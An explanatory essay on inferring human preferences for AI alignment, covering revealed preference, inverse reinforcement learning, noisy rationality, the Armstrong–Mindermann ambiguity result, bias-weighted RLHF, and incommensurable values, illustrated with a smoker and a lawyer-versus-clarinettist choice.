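In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that did not describe what goes on in their heads. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the utility people got from goods, but nobody could observe utility. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys tea and bread when she could have afforded coffee and cake, she reveals that she prefers the tea and bread. The theory requires only that she be consistent, which means she should never buy the coffee and cake when she could have afforded the tea and bread. Samuelson used the name "revealed preference" in the title of a 1948 article.

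Much of this method's appeal is that an economist who follows it never has to tell the shopper she is wrong about what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the method into AI, where researchers infer from a person's choices what she prefers and how strongly, and express this as a single number. In many papers on recommender systems, for example, researchers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

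In their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell applied the idea to sequences of actions. A driver who takes a slow side road may be heading for a fast one, so an observer can't judge each turn separately. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the driver's whole route is optimal.

Ng and Russell found that far too many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero function, whose margin is always zero. But nothing in the behaviour supports this preference, since a driver who chose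 one road over another may have been close to indifferent between them.

Inverse reinforcement learning works well where people mostly agree about what counts as doing well. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists its uses in robotics, autonomous vehicles in heavy traffic, and Google Maps navigation around the world. Drivers usually want to reach their destination, and their mistakes are mostly small.

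### Allowing for errors

Since nobody chooses perfectly, researchers usually replace the rule that people choose what they prefer with noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to exp(β × *R*(*c*)), where *R*(*c*) is the option's reward to her. With two options, A and B, this means that

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = β × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)].

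If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better option. She also makes fewer errors when the options differ more in value. With β = 1, she picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3.

The off-switch paper uses β in the opposite sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by β where the formula above multiplies by it, so a perfectly rational person has a β of 0 and someone who chooses at random has an infinite β. For a gap of 1 and a β of 4, the person chooses the better option 98 per cent of the time in the formula above and 56 per cent of the time in theirs.

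A person's errors can show an observer how strong her preferences are. If she never errs, she will take tea over coffee every time, whether she slightly prefers it or can't stand coffee. If she errs a little, she might take tea 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent experts from its results for this reason. It also notes that a machine that assumes the wrong amount of noise infers a rescaled reward. If the true β is 2 and the machine assumes 1, every difference in reward comes out twice as large, but the person's ranking is unchanged. The wrong assumption matters only when the machine compares her reward with something else, such as another person's reward or the downside of interrupting her.

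Bajgar and his colleagues present Bayesian IRL as a way to put Russell's three principles into practice. They use the noisy-rationality formula to connect rewards with actions. So their machine is uncertain about what the person wants, as Russell's second principle requires, but takes for granted how her wants produce her choices.

### Cigarettes or gum

Suppose a man can have a cigarette or a piece of nicotine gum, and takes the cigarette 80 per cent of the time. The formula gives ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 for β times the reward gap. What the machine concludes depends on β:

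- β = 1: the cigarette is better for him by 1.39.
- β = 2: the cigarette is better for him by 0.69.
- β = −1: the gum is better for him by 1.39.

A negative β describes someone who is more likely to choose an option the worse it is. Nobody behaves that way in general, and researchers normally require β to be positive. But a negative β is a less absurd description of a single habit that someone wants to break.

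A less strange model adds a term for temptation, *t*, which pulls him towards the cigarette without making it any better for him. With β = 1, the reward gap and *t* must now add up to 1.39. If *t* is 0, he prefers the cigarette by 1.39. If *t* is 2, the gap is −0.61 and he prefers the gum. Both versions predict that he will smoke 80 per cent of the time. A machine could watch him for another ten years and estimate that rate more precisely, but it still couldn't tell whether he prefers the cigarette or the gum.

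*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate about when the noisy-rationality formula is safe. Even with unlimited data, a machine that assumes the formula will learn the right way to act only if the person takes the best action most often. If the man would be better off with the gum, his smoking breaks that condition, and observing more of it won't correct the machine's error.

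The rest of a smoker's behaviour does not settle what he values. He may have bought nicotine patches, asked a friend to hide his lighter and told his doctor that he wants to stop. Most people would conclude that he values his health and gives in to temptation. But buying patches is behaviour too, and an observer could just as well conclude that he prefers to smoke, all things considered, and buys patches out of occasional guilt or to please his wife. To choose between these explanations, the machine needs some reason to treat buying the patches as his considered judgement and smoking as a lapse.

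### Why simplicity does not help

The smoker's case is an instance of a general theorem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume that the machine can already predict what she would do in any situation. It then has to infer which reward function and planner produced that behaviour.

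For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question proves this, since it would produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted.

This ambiguity is worse than those researchers already knew about. Doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it does no harm because it changes no choices. If two reward functions recommend the same action in one situation, the machine can often tell them apart by watching the person in others, provided she chooses well. But if she might be choosing badly in some unknown way, more observation may not help.

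Scientists who face many theories that fit the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function together as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They found three absurd pairs that come out close to the simplest possible. For a man who smokes on weekdays and chews gum on Sundays, the pairs are:

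- *He is indifferent.* His reward is always zero, and his planner makes him smoke on weekdays and chew gum on Sundays whatever he wants.
- *He is perfectly rational.* His reward is 1 for doing exactly what he does at each moment and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *He is perfectly anti-rational.* His reward is −1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

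The absurd pairs are so simple because each consists of a description of the man's behaviour and a few extra lines. Any pair that fits his behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than that description.

A sensible account of the man would have to be longer, because it would also include how far his behaviour departs from his interests. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what she will pay for something. A full account of her biases would have to cover the size of the effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody can infer these facts from her behaviour without first deciding what she ought to have paid.

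They acknowledge that this last step is an argument and not a proof, because nobody has precisely defined a sensible account. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct account of human beings is a single character. But another of their results makes the length of the sensible account matter less. Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even if the sensible account were very short, there would be another of about the same length in which the man wants the exact opposite and consistently fails to get it.

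The potential losses are large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about a machine's loss, meaning the difference between what it achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the true reward function. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, under at least one of them it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be extremely difficult to get the missing assumption from biology, and that doing so would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Some cognitive scientists explain biases as efficient shortcuts for the environments in which people evolved, and a machine could use a theory like that to work out what planner to expect. But people often have goals that evolution doesn't explain as shortcuts, as when a man uses a condom because he doesn't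 want children.

People still judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Designers will have to build some of these assumptions into the machine, since it can't learn them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from statements about what is.

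### Good manners and mistaken beliefs

Philosophers and economists had already objected to revealed preference on grounds other than weakness of will. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If a woman tries to stop torture because the thought of it makes her ill, she acts from sympathy, and she will feel better if she succeeds. If the thought doesn't make her feel any worse, but she believes torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she acts from commitment. A choice made from commitment is no guide to the chooser's own welfare. Weber's pacifist is another example of commitment.

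Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. This annoys the first boy. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If choices reveal preferences, the second boy has a point. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, and he had expected the second to be polite too.

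Russell can reply that preferences, as he defines them, cover whole futures, including the boy's wish to behave well. The boy then prefers a future in which he politely takes the small apple to one in which he grabs the large one. This saves the principle that people choose what they prefer, but makes it less useful to a machine. A machine that records the choice as "small apple over large apple" will keep buying him small apples. To record it correctly, the machine needs information about why he chose as he did, which is what the choice was supposed to reveal. Sen anticipated this reply, remarking that one can define a person's interests so broadly that he furthers them whatever he does.

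He also objected to economists using one ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen, because these can differ. He called someone with a single ranking for every purpose a rational fool.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead, and his choice doesn't show that he would rather be dead than married to her. For Hausman, a preference is a person's comparison of two options based on everything she thinks relevant, and it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs about what the options are. People also have preferences between outcomes they will never be able to choose between.

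*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a computational example of the same problem. Someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would give in, or she may have set out for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. If a machine assigns a high probability to her having believed the noodle shop was open, it will treat her route as evidence that she loves noodles.

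Hausman's argument counts more against Samuelson than against Russell. Samuelson's method leaves out beliefs, whereas Russell treats behaviour only as fallible evidence of preferences. Hausman accepts that economists can infer preferences from choices when they know enough about people's beliefs. Commitment is harder for Russell to handle, because the machine needs information about a person's reasons as well as her beliefs, and the formula has no term for reasons.

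### Building the mistakes into the model

Russell has never claimed that people are rational. In *Human Compatible* he discusses Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played moves that guaranteed his defeat, but it would be silly to infer that he wanted to lose. A machine has to understand the limits of human thinking to see what he was trying to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026), which Russell co-wrote, calls IRL's assumption that people choose almost optimally "a big limitation" when people are still learning.

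The natural response is to put known biases into the model. Evans and colleagues started from the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes he could stop. A model that treats his smoking as random error may predict him well and still miss what he values. They modelled temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay *d* is divided by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1 and *d* in days:

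- $100 today is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = 55, so the person takes the $100.
- $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / 31 = 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110 / 32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110.

On the thirtieth day she will change her mind and take the $100. Similarly, someone may set out for a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way.

Evans and colleagues gave their program a record of three outings by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. When the program's model of her left out temptation, the inferred preference was for doughnuts. Adding temptation to the model made the café the more likely preference, with a probability of only 0.59, though this rose when the researchers assumed less random error in her choices. They also asked 120 people to rate explanations for why someone with a record of choosing the café had ended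 up at the doughnut shop or taken the long way round. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The researchers gave the program the hypothesis that people are tempted by what is close at hand, but not the hypothesis that some people are tempted by vegetables. The first hypothesis allowed the program to reason much as people do.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) models another weakness, imperfect memory, to explain some apparently irrational behaviour. Someone who goes back to check a door she has already locked may have forgotten locking it, and may value security no more than anyone else. The paper concedes that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about any such list of biases, because nobody knows what is missing from it. They would prefer to derive the biases from the limits on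 people's time and computing power.

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that some kinds of irrationality even help a machine infer a person's rewards, provided the machine knows which kind the person has.

Another remedy is to ask people what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how researchers have extended the noisy-rationality formula from actions to comparisons, written reward functions and ordinary speech, so a machine can treat what someone says as another noisy choice. Suppose the smoker, asked on different days, says nine times out of ten that he would rather have the gum. With β = 1, his words give a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 in favour of the gum, while his conduct gives 1.39 in favour of the cigarette. To explain the difference of 3.58, the machine could infer that he prefers the gum but temptation distorts his conduct,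 or that he prefers the cigarette but embarrassment distorts his answers. Asking him helps a great deal if the machine assumes that people are more honest about smoking than they are strong-willed, but that assumption has to come from something other than his answers.

### How much harm does a wrong model do?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers the worst case, but a designer might ask how wrong a machine would be if its model of people were only slightly inaccurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, a model that is almost exactly right can still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. But they proved this by constructing a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the machine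 happens to see, and they think such people are unlikely to exist.

The good news concerns better-behaved cases. Roughly, the assumption is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate even better never leads her to switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and *c* is a constant that is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. Halving *D* halves the limit on the error, so better psychology leads to better inferences. The pattern also held in simulations and in experiments with people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft.

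This is encouraging for tasks like landing a spacecraft, where everyone knows what the player wants, but it helps less with the smoker. The researchers calculate *D* by comparing a person's choices with what the model predicts from her true reward function. If the gum is better for the man by 1.39, the standard formula predicts that he will smoke 20 per cent of the time, which is badly wrong. If the cigarette is better for him by 1.39, the formula predicts exactly what he does. A designer therefore can't tell whether the model is good without knowing what the man wants. Hong and her colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the data identify a single correct reward function.

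The kind of mistake seems to matter more than the amount of noise. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that she places little value on the larger reward. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), errors caused by a wrong prior generally shrank as observations accumulated, but an error remained when the machine used the wrong formula to convert choice probabilities into preferences. Russell's defence of assistance games relied on a broad prior and gradual convergence, which can correct a wrong prior but not a wrong formula.

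Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people who don't yet know what they like, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assumed only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, meaning she eventually does about as well as if she had always picked the best genre. A machine can then learn which genre is best for her, but they proved that no method can guarantee learning her whole reward function. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she would mind a comedy. If she keeps making noisy choices while her estimates improve, the machine can learn much more about her reward function.

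Schwarzer and colleagues tested how well programs learn from a demonstrator who is consistently wrong. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target and was scored by how much of the distance it covered. In the hardest condition, the demonstrations circled around the wrong place. Three standard methods of learning from demonstrations, one of them a form of IRL, scored 0 or less, so on average the arm ended up no closer than it had started. A program trained with the true rewards scored 0.96.

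The researchers' own method scored 0.93. They trained it on 1,280 practice tasks, giving it both the misleading demonstrations and the correct rewards, and it learned to infer the rewards from the demonstrations. It also learned to infer what a demonstrator wanted from gestures. In a task that involved picking up an object and moving it, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The method still scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a program given the true rewards.

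The method needs no list of human biases, which answers the complaint that researchers will never finish compiling one. It does need the demonstrator to make the same kinds of mistakes during training and afterwards and, most importantly, examples labeled with the correct rewards. A simulator can provide those examples for a robot arm, but for the smoker, somebody would have to label thousands of similar lives with what the people living them really wanted.

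### Turning down the weight on bad answers

Developers who train language models by RLHF use the noisy-rationality formula to model people's comparisons between two answers, usually with a single β for everyone. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the feedback is biased. One of their questions, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

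For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one, and simulated people who prefer the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a language model on these preferences in the usual way, with β fixed at 1. The model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training and 1.8 per cent afterwards. The training worked as designed, since the model learned what the simulated people preferred.

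In the alternative version, another language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias. The researchers gave a lower β to choices that were more likely to be biased, so those choices counted for less. With the same biased feedback, the trained model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time. When the simulated people preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model answered correctly 1.8 per cent of the time with a fixed β and 53.5 per cent with an adjusted one.

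This method can reverse the conclusion about the smoker. Suppose the judge distrusts his choices of cigarettes and gives them a β of 0.2, but leaves the gum at 1. The reward gap that best fits his choices is then about 0.35 in favour of the gum, even though he smokes 80 per cent of the time. Any β below 0.25 for the cigarettes makes the gap favour the gum.

The method's success depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognized less than 55 per cent of the time, the share rose by at most one point. For some biases, the judge favoured the biased answer. The researchers corrected this by checking it against about 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its verdicts where necessary, which they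 couldn't have done without knowing the correct answers.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Logic determines the correct answer to the Linda question. Horter and her colleagues recognize that other cases are more delicate, and that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They respond that they do this only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also cite their own earlier finding that people sometimes want a machine to follow their intentions rather than their literal instructions.

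That defence is convincing for arithmetic and weaker for almost everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break the rules of expected utility. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Another study found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine that uses one group's idea of a mistake will sometimes correct people who don't think they have made one.

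The smoker might say that he knows the risks and enjoys the cigarettes. He might be right, or he might be unable to rank pleasure against health, or tobacco advertising might have done much to create his craving. A designer who fixes β at 1 assumes that he smokes because he prefers to, while one who adds a large temptation term assumes that he doesn't. Both have judged which of his choices count as mistakes before the machine observes any of them.

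The judgement is easy to miss because it appears in the program as a parameter. Horkheimer complained that, on the modern view, reason can't judge ends. Here the engineers can't avoid deciding what is worth wanting, but they can do it without noticing, by choosing a default value. None of the papers on reward inference compares this with Horkheimer's complaint, though Armstrong and Mindermann come close when they invoke Hume.

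Letting each person decide which of her own choices were mistakes is the most attractive solution, but the designers would still have to decide which of her opinions and actions count for more. A man who asks a friend to hide his lighter has given an opinion about his own smoking, and a machine that respected it would be hard to accuse of imposing its designers' values. But his opinion is itself behaviour that has to be interpreted, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's views of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. To follow his request, the designers would have to give more weight to what he says on a calm afternoon than to what he does at midnight.

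## Can a utility function hold what people value?

Even if the designers have settled which of the smoker's choices count as mistakes, and the machine interprets him correctly, an assistance game still requires it to represent what he wants as a utility function, with one number for each outcome. Horkheimer and Adorno's charge that modern thought reduces value to quantity applies most directly to this requirement.

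### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for the usual approach to making AI systems respect human values. Its followers assume that preferences adequately represent what people value, and that acting rationally means satisfying those preferences as far as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and RLHF depend on some version of these assumptions.

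A preference orders two options but leaves out the reasons for the ordering. Suppose a woman choosing a birthday card for her brother picks one with a joke about his cooking over a plain one. She may think it funnier or more affectionate. A utility function that gives the joke card 7 and the plain card 5 fits both explanations. If the shop also sells a card with a funnier but crueller joke, she would buy it if she wanted the funniest card but not if she wanted the most affectionate one, and a machine can't tell from the two numbers which she wanted.

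Philosophers call "funny" and "affectionate" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate a thing. "Better" is a thin concept, which only evaluates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of thick concepts, so a machine that learns only the preferences will often generalize them wrongly.

A defender can reply that designers could include humour and affection as inputs to the utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but point out that such inputs are much harder to measure than height or price. To judge whether an action was helpful, a machine has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it. That is a serious engineering problem, but it doesn't rule out using a utility function for the final weighing. The REVOIR agents, for example, already keep the user's intent in ordinary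 language and use numbers to compare plans.

Another limitation is easier to remove. The reward function in the basic game scores one step at a time, so it can't account for a promise made last month unless the description of the current state includes it. A utility function defined over whole histories can account for it, and Russell's definition of preferences already covers whole futures.

The final weighing is harder to defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be able to judge each country on freedom and on security, but not say how much security a given amount of freedom is worth. They therefore model a decision in three steps: people evaluate the options by several standards, put those evaluations on a common scale where they can, and then decide.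 Using a utility function means assuming that people can always complete the second step.

Critics accept that a utility function often can hold what people value. People readily weigh quality against price when they buy groceries and time against comfort when they travel, so a single score suits a program that books buses and trains. But they object to using one score for everything a person cares about. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) share this objection and add that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

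### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The best-known argument that people sometimes can't complete the middle step uses an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The salary figures here are added for illustration:

1. She prefers neither the law career, at $100,000 a year, nor the music career.
2. She prefers the law career at $101,000 to the same career at $100,000.
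3. She still doesn't prefer the law career at $101,000 to the music career.
4. So she did not value the original two careers equally. If she had, the extra $1,000 would have settled the matter.

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good, though some use the word in other senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the version of the argument that concerns preferences goes back to the 1950s. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected-utility theory, hinted at it in 1954.

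Some philosophers reply that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and she just doesn't know which. Others, notably John Broome, think the word "better" is vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, there may be no definite answer to whether law is better for her than music.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, thinks people can still compare two options when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and she thinks such a small difference in creativity can't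 make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. I find this argument less convincing than the example, because similar reasoning about removing one grain at a time from a heap of sand would prove that a single grain is a heap.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, rejects the minority view that people in such cases are merely ignorant, but he doesn't try to refute it. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the student would still have found the choice hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

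### What the machine does with a hard choice

Now suppose a machine is advising the woman about her career. It gives equal odds to two hypotheses about her:

| | Law | Music |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to be a lawyer | 1 | 0 |
| She wants to be a clarinettist | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two careers tie at 0.5. If a pay rise makes the law career worth 0.01 more under both hypotheses, law scores 0.51 and the machine recommends it. The woman wouldn't let so small a rise decide her future. Adding a third hypothesis, that she values both careers at exactly 0.5, wouldn't help, because the rise breaks that tie as well.

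The machine has treated incommensurability as ignorance. Some philosophers think there is a fact about which career is better for her and she just doesn't know it. If they are right, the machine may be right to hedge. But the basic assistance game assumes that the person knows her own θ. If she knows everything about her preferences and still doesn't rank the two careers, the machine has no hidden ranking to discover.

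The machine may ask her which career she prefers. Suppose it expects her to answer correctly nine times out of ten, so that asking raises the expected value of its choice from 0.5 to 0.9. She says she can't decide, the machine presses her, and she says "law" to end the conversation. The machine now assigns a probability of 0.9 to her wanting to be a lawyer. It would change its recommendation only if the value of the music career rose by more than 0.8.

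Wang points out that someone who picks one of two options may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking it over. He argues that these cases look the same in records of choices, so a machine trained on those records can't reliably learn what people value.

He may be slightly too pessimistic. Benavoli and colleagues model a person forced to choose between incomparable options as weighing two standards against each other, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. Their formula implies that this variation, unlike ordinary error, does not shrink when the stakes rise equally on both sides. Suppose she picks music 60 per cent of the time. If every difference between the careers were ten times as large, noisy rationality would predict 98 per cent, because people make fewer errors when more is at stake. The model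 with varying weights would still predict 60 per cent, because both sides of the trade-off have grown equally. A machine that observed her choices in small and large versions of the same dilemma might therefore be able to distinguish this variation from error, provided that people really do vacillate in this way.

### Which utility function, or whether there is one

In the basic game, every hypothesis the machine can consider assigns a number to every outcome. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a preprint first posted in 2025, argues that this limits what the machine can be uncertain about. He calls Russell's proposal a genuine improvement on machines with a fixed target. But he says an assistance game can represent only uncertainty about which utility function a person has, not uncertainty about whether she has one at all.

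The basic game in effect assigns a prior probability of 0 to the hypothesis that the woman has no complete ranking of careers, so no evidence can raise that probability, even if she hesitates for years.

Spizzirri also argues that the utility function the machine is meant to estimate doesn't exist. He relies on Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for the machine to learn, however much data it has.

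The distinction between asking which utility function a person has and asking whether one exists is sound, and anyone can check it against the definition of the game without relying on Berlin. The claim that the utility function doesn't exist does depend on Berlin. Spizzirri, the preprint's author, sometimes presents his conclusion as following if Berlin is right, and sometimes writes as if Berlin had shown that the assumption of a utility function is false. He says the lack of a common measure is a fact about values and not a result of ignorance, but he gives little argument against philosophers who disagree.

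A machine might avoid the problem by asking the woman how she wants such conflicts resolved. Spizzirri replies that her views about this are values too, and can conflict in the same way. I don't think this shows that asking would fail, because someone with no general way to rank family against work may still be quite sure that she won't move abroad while her father is alive, and a machine could learn that rule.

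### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

Defenders of utility functions usually reply that the numbers only summarize a person's consistent choices. On this view, a machine that assigns 12 to a friendship and 9 to a car hasn't reduced friendship to a quantity, any more than a librarian reduces novels to quantities by numbering the shelves.

The reply is fair, but such a summary isn't always available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the basic theorem that a utility function can represent someone's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are transitive and complete. The clarinettist's preferences aren't complete, since completeness requires that, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

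Whether people's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, preferences are complete, because a person faced with two options will end up with one of them. But the utility function then also records arbitrary picks. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, completeness is doubtful. The encyclopedia's example is whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Russell treats choices as fallible evidence of preferences, so he can't easily take the first view and needs another reason to think people's judgements are complete.

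Philosophers have argued that a person with gaps in her ranking can lose money through a series of choices, each of which seems reasonable to her. Suppose the woman has the law job at $101,000. She swaps it for the music career, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps that for the law job at $100,000, for the same reason. She is now back in law, earning $1,000 a year less. Johan Gustafsson has developed the fullest version of this argument.

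Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Elliott Thornley, who replied that she can avoid the loss by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up the law job at $101,000, she would refuse the same job at $100,000. The drawback is that she can no longer decide from her current options alone, because she also has to remember what she has rejected. That seems a reasonable requirement, and most people meet it without noticing.

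Many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself. The woman passes this test because she could put music above both law jobs, below both, or between them. A machine that gives her a single utility function has to choose one of these rankings, or a tie, on her behalf.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that the orthodox theory calls such people irrational and gives them no advice, even though incomplete preferences are common. They want to revise the theory, but any revision has to deal with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In a version with the two careers, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes gets the law offer and which gets the music offer, then adds $100 to the left one. The woman seems to have good reason to take the left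 envelope, since each is equally likely to contain either career and only the left one has the extra $100. But if she could see inside both envelopes, she wouldn't prefer the left one, whichever career it contained. Two sensible rules therefore give different answers, and decision theorists disagree about which to give up.

The puzzle also helps to explain the machine's mistake. Choosing on the basis of $100 is sensible for someone who can't see inside the envelopes. The woman can see which career is which, but the machine treats her choice as if the offers were sealed.

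### Several utility functions instead of one

A machine could keep a set of utility functions for one person. Robert Nau showed that if one drops the completeness condition from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the person's preferences. The person prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every member of the set.

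Wang suggests building this into the machine. It would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and would count an option as better only if they all agreed. Suppose the law career scores 8 for income and 3 for artistic satisfaction, and the music career scores 3 and 8. One model gives income 60 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 40 per cent:

| | 60% on income | 40% on income | Average |
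|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Law | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Law, income raised to 8.5 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.75 |
| Law, income raised to 11 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7 |

After the small rise, a machine that averages the two models recommends law, but one that requires them to agree still reports a hard choice, because the second model rates music above law, 6 to 5.2. After the large rise, both models rate law higher. The machine that requires agreement therefore behaves like the woman in Raz's example, though it uses the same numbers as the machine that averages. Wang offers this as an idea and hasn't tested it.

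This makes the charge about quantity more precise. Horkheimer and Adorno objected to reducing things to numbers and then reducing those numbers to one. A set of utility functions avoids the second step but keeps the numbers. None of the papers on incomplete preferences discusses Horkheimer and Adorno. The designers still have to decide which weights are reasonable. If they narrowed the range of weights to between 45 and 55 per cent, the rise in income needed to settle the choice would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.1.

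Representing what a person values with several utility functions instead of one can leave a robot undecided. Benavoli and colleagues proved their results about deferring to such a person only for cases where one option is better according to every function. In the remaining cases the robot does nothing. They also assume that the person turns down a new option unless it is clearly better, so a lawyer offered a place in an orchestra stays a lawyer, even though she would have turned down the law firm if she had started as a clarinettist.

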